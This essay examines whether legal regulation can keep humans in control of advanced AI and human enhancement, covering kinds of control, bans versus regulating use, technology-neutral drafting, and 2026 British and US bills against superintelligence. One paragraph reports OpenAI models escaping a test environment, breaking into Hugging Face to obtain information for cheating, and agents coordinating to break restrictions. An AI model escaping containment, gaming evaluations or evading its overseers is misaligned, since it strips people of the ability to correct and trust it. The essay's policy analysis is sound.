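# Can legal regulation keep humans in control of advanced AI and human-enhancement technologies?

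## What it means for law to keep humans in control

Governments routinely use law to control dangerous technologies. They license nuclear reactors, require tests of medicines before sale and make carmakers pay for faulty brakes. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether law can do the same for AI systems that may eventually outthink their makers, and for drugs, implants or genetic changes that improve people's abilities. Some think nobody can prevent such technologies, so law should focus on how people use them. Others want legislatures to ban the most dangerous ones, and still others doubt that law can keep humans in control, or that it should try.

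AI and human enhancement are discussed together partly because of an old argument that either could produce superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that progress would then run away "beyond any hope of control". He thought that computers or large networks might become superhumanly intelligent, or that people might, through closer links with computers or through biology. He called the human route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier, since the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in humans. If he was right, a law that restricted only machines would leave the human route open, and unenhanced people could lose control to enhanced people as easily as to machines.

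Thirty years later, the Ukrainian legal scholars Karchevskyi, Losych and Germanov (2023) responded to Vinge in *Socialization of Artificial Intelligence and Transhumanism*, arguing that effective regulation could keep humanity in control of both technologies. But regulating enhancement differs from regulating AI, because an AI system is a product that somebody owns and an enhanced person has rights. Rules about AI restrict its makers and users, while rules about enhancement restrict what people may do with their own bodies.

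### The terms, and what exists in late 2026

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, though each bill that would ban it defines it differently. The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

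Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) notes that the ethical literature normally limits the term to biomedical interventions, such as drugs, surgery, implants and genetic changes. Vinge's idea of amplification was broader and included a scientist using a good workstation. Much of what he hoped for, such as mobile network access, reached the public as ordinary electronics outside the body.

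Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should be able to, fundamentally improve human capacities through technology. Tzimas (2025), in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, distinguishes it from post-anthropocentrism, which gives up the central place of humans and in some versions welcomes their replacement by other kinds of being. He also points out that legal systems contain no formal definition of "human", because lawyers have always assumed they can recognize one. Without a definition, no statute settles whether government by heavily enhanced people would count as "humans in control". A transhumanist could accept that it does, but someone who thinks those people are no longer human could not.

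The two technologies have advanced at very different speeds. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Methods for monitoring them and making them do what their developers intend remain imperfect.

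Human enhancement has made less progress. Cosmetic surgery and performance-enhancing drugs are widely used, and some healthy people take medicines hoping to improve their memory or concentration. Brain implants are still experimental. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported in November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the company Neuralink start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant lets paralysed people operate computers with their brain activity, and a little over thirty people have taken part in the company's work so far. Memory implants are at an earlier stage. A 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls them "still largely exploratory". Genetic changes for higher intelligence or much longer life remain proposals, as does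 copying minds into computers. Vinge's guess that enhancement would be the easier route looks wrong so far, at least for anything inside the body.

### Treatment and enhancement

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and passes them to the auditory nerve of a deaf person. Most legislators would readily call it treatment. A healthy lawyer might want a different implant to help her remember her case files. It would sit in the hippocampus, the part of the brain that forms new memories, where it would read the activity of some cells and stimulate others in a pattern that helps the brain store new information. Most people would call that enhancement, but a patient with a brain injury could receive the same device as treatment.

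Research on brain stimulation for memory already points towards both therapy and enhancement. A 2022 paper, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, describes one model of hippocampal signals that can "restore and even enhance" memory processing in rodents, other primates and humans. According to a 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, the eight patients in the first human trial, who had epilepsy or brain injury, did about 35 per cent better at recognising an image after a delay. Nobody has yet shown that the effect holds in larger groups or on other tasks. A 2024 study, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, had more mixed results. Stimulation significantly changed performance in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, with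 roughly one loss for every two gains. The human studies were all on patients, and Dong Song of the University of Southern California, whose team helped to develop the method, told Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer’s to PTSD*, that therapy is his laboratory's main aim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a technology counts as enhancement depends on how it is used, and developers can almost always justify their work by pointing to some therapeutic use. A legislature that wanted to forbid memory enhancement but allow memory treatment therefore could not do so by banning particular devices. It would have to define which uses count as enhancement, and the encyclopedia discusses three ways to do that.

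One option is to count as treatment whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors disagree about the purpose of medicine, and they have a long record of expanding it to cover new problems. If neurologists endorsed implants for ordinary forgetfulness, the lawyer's device would become treatment simply because they had endorsed it.

Another test is normal function, which defines treatment as restoring people to what others of their age and sex can do. A cochlear implant clearly counts as treatment. Vaccines do not obviously count, because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level. A champion whose injury left her with average ability would have no claim to care. One question in the encyclopedia is whether, on this test, a powered wheelchair should slow down at the distance where someone walking would tire.

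The remaining approach is to require a diagnosis. This fits much of medical practice, but new diagnoses are easy to coin. It also has little effect once a product is on the market, because in countries such as the United States a doctor may prescribe an approved treatment "off-label", for a purpose the regulator never assessed. The distinction still has clear cases at both ends, but a statute that uses it must depend on purpose, which is harder to observe than a piece of hardware.

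Existing law mostly avoids the problem. In *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for Human Enhancement Technologies* (2019), Warso, Gaskell and colleagues surveyed twelve countries and did not find the term "human enhancement" in any of their statutes. Legislators use other categories instead, such as medical devices. In European Union law, a device is medical if its maker says it has a medical purpose, so two identical devices can fall under different rules. A 2017 regulation narrowed that gap by also covering a list of products with no medical purpose. The American definition of a medical device is wider and includes things their makers intend to affect "the structure or any function of the body", which would seem to cover the lawyer's implant however the maker advertised it.

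The rules for the surgeon differ again. In Poland a procedure counts as a medical service if a medical professional performs it, whatever its aim. In Sweden the classification depends mainly on the aim, so fitting the implant in a healthy person would not normally count as health care, although courts have sometimes decided otherwise in insurance cases.

### Three senses of control

People in this debate use "control" for three things. Operational control is an overseer's power to understand, override or stop a system while it runs. Overseers lose it when an AI system acts against their wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The usual legal proposal is a compulsory "kill switch", hardware or software that interrupts the machine. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, considers such switches necessary but far from sufficient. A person with a switch may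 also fail to use it. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, describes a weapon that scans the ground, picks the target and proposes the attack, leaving a human only the final approval. People tend to accept what a machine suggests, so that approval may give the human little control.

Societal control is a community's power to decide which technologies anyone builds, and for what. Timcke, in *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, similarly defines control rights as the power to determine who shapes AI, for what purposes and for whose benefit. He observes that a handful of firms in the West and China have mostly held that power, while most of the Global South imports the results. Timing makes societal control hard even for rich states. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is young, society could still redirect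 it but does not know what harm it will do. When a British Royal Commission studied the motor car in 1906, for example, it worried mainly about dust. By the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

Personal control is a person's power over their own body and the devices in it. Transhumanists claim it as morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body or to leave it unchanged. Karchevskyi and colleagues credit the idea to Anders Sandberg and want law to protect it, within the limits of general security. The closest right in existing law is the right to bodily integrity, which constitutions or statutes protect, according to Warso and colleagues. Implants complicate matters because a patient can have full rights over her body but none over the implant's software, which someone else may control.

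A single law can secure one kind of control and lose another. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The Act gave Parliament substantial societal control over new drugs, including any that might improve healthy people's thinking, but adults lost some personal control over what they take. A statute that required a kill switch in every AI system would strengthen operational control but leave companies free to choose what they build. Conversely, a public authority could vet every new model and still approve one that its operators cannot reliably stop.

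A legal right to enhancement can reduce personal control. If a legislature gave every adult a right to any implant, people who gained an edge from one might put pressure on others to get it too, just as an athlete who gains an edge from a drug puts pressure on rivals to take it. The right to enhance would then weaken the freedom to refuse, and only a collective rule could protect that freedom.

### The tools, and whom they reach

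Regulation can mean binding commands, state incentives (financial or otherwise), or, most loosely, every social and commercial pressure on behaviour. Legislators work mainly with commands and incentives.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids an activity outright | San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019 (Chesterman) |
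| Licensing | Forbids an activity unless an authority approves it | Neuralink needed the FDA's approval to start its trial, and would need a further one to sell the implant (Silverman) |
| Conduct duties | Allow an activity but prescribe how people carry it out | Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making sets transparency rules for administrative decisions (Chesterman) |
| Liability | Makes someone pay for harm after it happens | Responsibility for crashes of self-driving cars is moving from driver to manufacturer (Chesterman) |
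| Criminal offences | Punish a person for wrongful conduct | Singapore made it an offence in 2017 to interfere with trials of autonomous vehicles (Chesterman) |
| Subsidies | Pay for work that the state wants | US defence and health agencies funded Song's memory research (Ballon) |
| Taxes | Make an activity dearer without forbidding it | In the EU, cosmetic surgery escapes value-added tax only if it treats an illness, injury or malformation (Warso and colleagues) |

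The tools overlap. Legislatures usually back a prohibition with a criminal offence, and a licensing scheme prohibits an activity for anyone without a licence. The larger difference is timing. A prohibition or a licence applies before any harm occurs, while liability comes afterwards, which may be too late for some harms. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay on the economics of regulation, lists taxes, subsidies, liability and advance rules as the standard remedies for market failure, and doubts that they can contain AI.

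Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, bases his analysis on the premise that human law cannot control AI machines directly and reaches them only through the humans who write, own, deploy and use them. Law works on minds that can follow a rule or weigh a penalty, so it cannot make a crow fly west instead of east. It can govern companies, which are legal persons, because human minds decide what they do. AI machines are a difficult case because they make decisions that take effect without a human acting for them, yet they are not legal persons. A victim can sue only the people or companies behind them. Gervais writes that if a machine does follow the law, it will be because someone built the rules, or a method of understanding them, into its code.

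Courts can generally trace damage back to people who program a machine to do harm or who cause harm through a coding error. The case is harder when a person sets a harmless goal and the machine selects a destructive way to reach it. Gervais thinks this can break the causal link that courts rely on, making it unfair to hold the programmer, owner or user liable. Chesterman expects existing principles of liability, with additions such as compulsory insurance, to handle most private uses of AI, and he insists that people stay accountable for what they do through a machine. The two views are closer than they sound, because a legislature can make an owner pay without proof of fault, even where nobody is clearly to blame.

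Karchevskyi and colleagues predict that as machines grow more complex, law will stop treating robots as objects and will assign them rights and duties, with a separate system of justice for disputes between robots. This prediction assumes that legal penalties would matter to robots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose question opens Gervais's article, asked why a robot would care if we imprisoned it for not paying.

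The premise seems accurate as a description of present law, and it applies to AI far more than to enhancement, since a court can still summon and punish an enhanced person. For AI, it means that law depends on operational control. A judge can order a company to shut a system down and can fine or jail the managers who refuse, but the order achieves nothing if nobody at the company can carry it out.

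## The case that prohibition is impossible and law should steer use instead

If law can reach machines only through people, legislators might do best to let the machines develop and concentrate on what people do with them. Karchevskyi and colleagues defend that approach for both AI and enhancement. They take seriously many fears about these technologies, including robots built to commit crimes, malicious software that harms large numbers of people through their implants, corporations that steer human evolution, and tiny self-copying machines that consume all living matter. They still think law can keep humanity in control, but not by forbidding the technologies.

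### Three questions

They ask the same three questions about each technology: whether to ban or regulate it, how to regulate it, and how to make people comply.

| Question | Answer for AI | Answer for enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or regulate? | A complete ban is impossible, so reward useful applications and limit misuse | The same, and also limit the destructive influence of global corporations |
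| How? | Give duties to developers, owners and users now, and to robots later | Require many independently designed solutions, and protect people's freedom over their bodies and reproduction |
| How to enforce? | Build a justice system for robots, probably run by robots | Monitor development and use, and train new professions that combine law and engineering |

For present-day AI, these answers are fairly conventional. The proposals for robots are more speculative. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now.

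Karchevskyi and colleagues cite a dispute from the late 1980s over the wreck of the S.S. Central America as an example of law that encourages a technology. A company called Columbus-America had found the ship and its treasure with a remotely controlled device, and a court recognised its claim. Karchevskyi and colleagues credit the ruling with explosive growth in underwater technology, but they give no figures, so the ruling's share in that growth is unclear. The case does show how a court can make a technology more profitable without a subsidy, by recognising what people achieve with it.

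Other opponents of prohibition want less law than Karchevskyi and colleagues, who want new duties, new crimes and a good deal of monitoring. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the "permissionless innovation" that the libertarian writer Adam Thierer advocates, in which government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself.

### The argument against a ban

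The main example for this view is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They cost much less to develop than nuclear weapons, and better information technology will lower the cost further, so somebody will develop them whatever the law says. If a legislature forbids the work, the police and security services will obey while criminals and terrorists carry on, leaving the state far worse equipped than the people it is supposed to stop. On this view, legislators should therefore give up on a complete ban, reward useful applications and limit abuse.

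In *Accelerating AI*, the American law professor McGinnis (2010) gives the first premise more support. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities and relatively few technologies, so inspectors know roughly what to look for. AI research, he writes, "can be done in a garage", and many different lines of work might lead to a machine with general human abilities. That is still true of much AI, including the software for a small armed drone, but much less true of the strongest systems, which developers now train in very large data centres. Matching those systems becomes cheaper once the methods have spread and the hardware has improved. Falling costs are therefore a good reason to doubt that a ban could last for ever, but a weaker reason to think it would fail from the start.

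Karchevskyi and colleagues rely mostly on the Ukrainian scholar V. I. Borisov for the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. Borisov holds that people will inevitably invent and spread technologies, however dangerous. McGinnis explains that they might do so because governments want the military advantage and companies want the profits. If the United States gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it, and he thinks the world could not verify a treaty, given how hard it has been to restrain Iran and North Korea. Even a ban on a country's own residents would be hard to enforce.

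These incentives are strong, but they can change. McGinnis expects research to continue partly because of private reward, and a ban would remove the legal market that supplies much of that reward. His argument about governments is harder to answer, because a government that wants a weapon does not need a commercial market for it.

The claim that a ban disarms the law-abiding depends on how legislators write the ban. They could exempt the police and the army, as firearms laws commonly do, so the example counts only against a complete ban. The claim also assumes that having the technology protects people from others who have it. This may be right for drones, since police might need autonomous ones to bring down a gang's, but it is wrong for an AI system that nobody can control, because it would be no use to the police either.

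Even if bans fail, it doesn't follow that regulating use would work. A criminal who ignores a ban on building autonomous weapons will also ignore a rule about using them safely. Karchevskyi and colleagues call for an effective system to monitor both development and use, but a state that had one could also use it to find forbidden work. Their best reply is probably that the same inspectors would see more under regulation than under a ban, because companies cooperate when they can keep their products and profits and hide their work when they can't.

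Karchevskyi and colleagues spend only a sentence or two on prohibiting enhancement, saying the answer is almost the same as for AI. But the premises of their argument about AI do not apply as easily to enhancement. A drug may be cheap to make and easy to hide, but a brain implant needs a surgeon, an operating theatre and years of maintenance. Better memories also would not give a gang more firepower than the police.

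### Joy and Kurzweil on how much to give up

In the best-known exchange on this subject, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) for "relinquishment" in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). He meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He worried most about self-replication, because something that copies itself can spread far beyond where it was released. He also thought governments had been able to keep much nuclear work in national laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

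Joy agreed that these technologies would be easy to copy, but he drew the opposite conclusion. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. As he tells it, the United States realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that hostile states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them. On that reasoning, a law-abiding developer who invents a technology first may be arming criminals. Karchevskyi and colleagues assume that criminals would develop autonomous weapons without help, and Joy's argument is much weaker where they are right. Restraint by a few leading developers could achieve a great deal if a technology is hard to invent and easy to copy, but it achieves less the easier the technology is to invent from scratch.

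The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, replied that he shared Joy's fears and had helped to inspire them, but that Joy wanted to give up too much. He argued that a government could not shut down nanotechnology, for example, as if it were a single project, because it grows out of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of technology. Giving up whole fields would also abandon people with cancer who might benefit from them, and would drive the work underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the dangerous expertise. Max More, another advocate of enhancement, had already dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

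In 2000 Kurzweil accepted some bans as part of what he called fine-grained relinquishment, though people often remember him as an opponent of bans. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quoted him as saying that these technologies "cannot be stopped". In 2000 he endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities able to replicate in a natural environment. He also gave the example of a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication. Under a design called the broadcast architecture, each device would instead have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which could refuse to send them. By his own account, he and Joy disagreed about "granularity", meaning how broad a ban could be before it became unworkable or did more harm than good.

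The argument that broad bans are harder to enforce than narrow ones is stronger than the claim that nobody can prohibit technology. A broad ban gives thousands of researchers with harmless aims a reason to evade it, while a narrow ban leaves most of them a legal way to work, so the authorities have fewer people to watch.

Kurzweil relied on regulators, surveillance and defensive technology to deal with the dangers that remained. His test case was the computer virus. Defences had kept pace despite fears that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers. He expected a far more vigorous response to anything that could kill on a large scale. Joy had already argued against relying on defensive technology. He wrote that a proposed immune system against rogue nanomachines could itself malfunction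 and attack the living world, and he doubted that anyone could build adequate defences in time.

Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is weaker than he suggests. Computer users can restore their files, so it makes sense to weigh the losses against the benefits. But if a pathogen escaped once and killed millions, biotechnology's benefits in other years would not make that acceptable. Kurzweil also judges imperfect bans more harshly than imperfect defences. He counts antivirus software as a success even though viruses still do damage, yet he objects to a broad ban because some people would evade it.

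He reasonably answers that the makers of a failed defence can study the failure and improve the next version, because the work is legal and many people are doing it. If a ban fails, the offenders may be the only people who understand the technology, and nobody will have prepared a defence against them. This argument is persuasive for computer viruses and perhaps for pathogens, where defenders learn by studying attacks. It is less persuasive if the first failure does so much damage that nobody gets the chance to improve the defence.

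### Paying for safe AI

McGinnis proposes that the United States pay for research into "friendly AI", by which he means AI with human-like abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people. He considers the usual fear of AI exaggerated because it projects human nature onto machines. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but AI is not a direct product of evolution and need not want power. He allows that some research might produce AI that seeks power, especially research in which versions of a system compete to survive. He thinks indifference is the more likely danger, since a machine might solve a problem in a way that hurts people because its program did not account for the harm. He expected indifference to be much easier to fix than malice, because programmers could make the machine give weight to human values, but sixteen years later developers still have no reliable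 way to do that.

The subsidy would work like American medical research grants, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects designed both to advance AI and to build in safeguards. McGinnis prefers grants to prizes because a prize needs a clear target, and the government cannot yet define friendly AI well enough to set one. For the same reason, it would be hard to write detailed safety requirements into law. He wants the programme to start small and grow if it succeeds. Friendly systems that kept a lead in computing power could then help people find ways to contain dangerous ones.

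McGinnis's plan is weakest where it relies on a modest public programme to stay ahead of private companies. This is unlikely, since he himself expects advances in AI to bring large private rewards. He admits that his plan is no guarantee and claims only that it is more practicable than relinquishment. That may be true, but governments could fund safety research and also forbid particular designs, as Kurzweil wanted to do for nanotechnology.

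McGinnis is also a little unfair to Joy. He treats an ethical oath for scientists as Joy's main method of enforcement, and easily shows that it would fail. Many scientists would refuse it, governments would not let their own researchers keep it, and nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. But in Wired, Joy also proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, on a much larger scale, with legal protection for trade secrets but much less privacy than companies were used to. He called verification difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. McGinnis also thinks AI research is too easy and too varied to inspect, but that separate argument depends on facts about computing that have changed since 2010.

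### Imperfect bans and useless bans

Karchevskyi and colleagues conflate two claims. The first is that an absolute prohibition is impossible. The second is that nobody can prohibit the development of technologies at all, and that a ban on AI research "cannot be effective in principle". The first is almost certainly true, because no law is obeyed perfectly, but the second does not follow from it. People break the laws against murder every day, yet nobody concludes that legislators should replace those laws with incentives for peaceful behaviour. A ban that some people break may still reduce the number of offenders, raise their costs, keep them away from honest investors and delay the technology.

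The best reply is that a ban on some technologies, unlike a law against murder, could fail because of a single violation. Preventing one murder saves a life even if others still happen, so a law against murder that works half the time does half the good. But a single laboratory that broke a ban on one of these technologies could cause the whole disaster, or publish the design for everyone else, even if 99 others obeyed.

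A ban that some developers evade can still delay a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups are developing a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A ban that stopped nine of the groups would reduce that to 5 per cent. The remaining group's cumulative risk would take ten years to reach 40 per cent, so the ban would delay that level of risk by roughly a decade. The value of the delay depends on how people use it, for instance on whether they find better safeguards.

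The numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Kurzweil's worry is, in effect, that the one group left would be the most reckless. If it worked in secret and took no precautions, and so had a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the ban would gain nothing in the first year. If the chance were 10 per cent, the ban would still be well worth having. The argument against prohibition therefore needs evidence about who would defy a particular ban and how dangerous they would be, which Karchevskyi and colleagues do not provide.

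Their own programme also contains prohibitions. They want criminal law to cover biological and cognitive interference with people, socially dangerous violations of bodily and reproductive freedom, and breaches of the rule that implants and similar technologies must come in several independent designs. Punishing someone who attacks another person's implant would restrict only misuse, but the rule about independent designs restricts what manufacturers build before anyone has misused anything. If they accept that criminal law can restrain manufacturers to that extent, they need a further reason why it could not forbid one especially dangerous product.

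### Should a law name the technology?

Karchevskyi and colleagues also want new laws to be technology-neutral, describing the wrong without mentioning the tool. Their example is Article 190 of the Ukrainian Criminal Code, on fraud. When they wrote, the maximum sentence was eight years in prison for fraud that was either large in scale or carried out "through illegal operations using electronic computers", compared with three years for simpler frauds.

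This made sense when the code came into force in 2001. Few people shopped or banked online, and most users were large corporations, so a fraudster with a computer was probably after a lot of money. Online payment has since become common, and so have small online swindles. Read literally, the clause now exposes a petty cheat to the same maximum penalty as someone who steals a fortune, only because he used a computer. The paper concludes that any law that refers to a specific technology will have a very short useful life.

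The later history of the clause mostly supports them. Kryzhevskyi, in *Current Issues of Criminal Liability for Fraud Committed Using Computers*, reports that in July 2024 the Supreme Court confined it to operations that would be impossible without a computer, so typing a false document does not count. This limit is sensible, but judges had to add it. Serbeniuk (2025), in *Criminal-Law Characteristics of the Offences under Article 190*, describes court practice as unsettled. Courts treated 33 per cent of cases of deceit in online sales as ordinary fraud and 67 per cent as computer fraud, although the facts were similar. Defendants who ran similar scams could therefore face very different sentences.

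Legislators have kept trying to add newer tools. Zozulia and Zozulia (2023) assessed an October 2023 bill on fraud through electronic communications. In July 2026, three members of parliament proposed adding AI to the computer clause. According to dev.ua's *Ukraine wants to criminalize fraud using AI and deepfakes. What MPs propose*, their bill would define AI systems partly by whether the output shows signs of human intellectual activity, which is vague even for a definition of AI.

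The Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, criticised the draft law in its *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026). It pointed out that Article 190 already punishes fraud however the offender deceives the victim, whether by telephone, chatbot or deepfake. It added that technical definitions date quickly, and that the draft's definition might clash with the one Ukraine will have to adopt from European Union law. As one alternative, it suggested the phrase "using artificial intelligence technologies", which it called neutral. This wording avoids a definition but still names the technology.

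Neutral drafting suits fraud because a victim who loses her savings to a forged letter suffers the same injury as one who loses them to a cloned voice. Kurzweil's ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, by contrast, is meant to stop an engineer from building one, before anyone has been hurt. A neutral law against causing mass death would apply only after the device had escaped, when punishing the engineer would help little. To act earlier, the law has to name the technology that people may not build, or at least describe it closely. A law requiring the independent designs that Karchevskyi and colleagues want would have to do the same, since a manufacturer has to know which products the duty covers.

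A legislature that always drafted neutrally would therefore give up many of its preventive rules. But specific rules do age as badly as Karchevskyi and colleagues say. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives a recent example from the European Union's AI Act. The Act's drafters defined a "serious incident" with AI systems in mind, meaning finished products. When legislators added rules for AI models, the trained programs inside those products, they reused the definition without adapting it. Legislators can limit this problem by putting technical definitions in a specialised law, which parliament can amend separately, and referring to that law in the main statute. The Ukrainian bill already does this for "information and communication systems", and the Research Service recommended it as the other option for AI.

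## The case for banning superintelligence and some human enhancements

Supporters of prohibition accept that a preventive law has to describe what people may not build, and some of them have drafted such laws. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence, with long prison sentences for offenders. The campaign against some human enhancements is older and produced a draft treaty in 2002. Both campaigns argue that certain technologies could do irreversible harm, so laws must be in place before the harm occurs.

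### Harm that nobody can undo

Programmers train a modern AI system instead of writing its instructions one by one. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, but understand little of how those numbers produce its decisions. Anthony Aguirre (2025) concludes in *Keep the Future Human* that a machine with more autonomy, breadth and intelligence than people would be "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand nor predict it. Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

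Other supporters make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, writes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody will control a superintelligence if its makers use "anything resembling today's technical methods", which leaves open that better methods might work. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 appeal called for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public widely consents, according to a signatory writing for the defence think tank RUSI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with over 800 other prominent people. If control is unsolved rather than impossible, a ban needs a way to end, but neither of September's proposals appears to have one.

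Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for a worldwide halt, give another reason for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. With superintelligence, they argue, the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again, so a method of control would have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any its designers had been able to test. This directly counters Kurzweil's expectation that defences would improve after each attack.

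Recent incidents support part of the argument. Sobel describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal information that would help them cheat. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than a thousand of its agents had got online and were coordinating to break its restrictions. Developers cannot reliably control even present systems. But people discovered these incidents and could still respond, so they are weaker evidence about a system that could prevent any response, which is what worries the prohibitionists.

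Even if the harm would be permanent, the case for waiting depends on how much people can reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose that a superintelligence built today had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control for good, and that ten years of research would reduce this to 2 per cent. Suppose also that a controlled one would bring equal benefits every year. Over the next *T* years, building now would bring an expected 0.9*T* years of benefits, while waiting would bring 0.98(*T* − 10). Waiting is better if *T* is more than about 122 years. If the research reduced the risk only to 9 per cent, *T* would have to be more than 910 years. This calculation includes only the future benefits lost in a catastrophe. Anyone who also counts the people it might kill has a much stronger reason to wait.

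Delay does permanent harm too, since some patients would die before a cure arrived. Aguirre answers that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Such tools could still speed up medicine and science. If he is right, a ban would do much less harm than the calculation assumes. But he may be underestimating how much of AI's value comes from the combination he wants to forbid, since an agent that can run a whole research project saves more labour than a tool that needs instructions.

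The last step of the argument is that a ban must come before the harm. A fine or damages award deters a company only if a court can impose it afterwards, and no court could do so if an AI system had overthrown the state. Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems, but combined with hard limits on compute. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

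A badly designed ban has the same problem, because a life sentence for building a superintelligence would come too late if the machine were already out of control. A useful ban therefore has to cover the work that leads up to superintelligence, and much of that work is ordinary AI research.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition, which matches the draft except that "capability" replaces "capabilities". The other provisions described here come from the draft, so their details may differ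 in the bill Sobel presented.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, without mentioning intelligence. It covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The advantage of this definition is that nobody has to decide whether a machine is cleverer than a person, and a system that is brilliant at mathematics but threatens nobody stays legal.

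The ban also covers systems that remain under control. A machine that could defeat the army but always obeyed its owner would still be illegal, although the argument that nobody can control superintelligence would not apply to it. Aguirre gives a different reason for banning it. He thinks many of the risks would remain even if developers learned to make AI do what they want, because a handful of companies could use obedient machines to take power from everyone else.

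A prosecutor could not easily prove that an unfinished system would one day meet the definition. The draft therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor". The Home Secretary would have to list certain items of each kind and could add others.

| Precursor | What the list must include | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and report their capacity |
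| Skills of an AI system | Cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills, and improving one on purpose is an offence |
| Research aims | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing the aim intentionally is an offence |

A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the main steps. Similarly, automated research is illegal only if the AI system shapes the goals, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore keep using AI in its research if its staff approved each stage first. Such approvals could easily become a formality because people tend to accept what a machine suggests, as Chesterman argues about weapons.

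A person commits the main offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Work designed to improve one of the listed skills counts automatically, however far the system is from superintelligence. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence.

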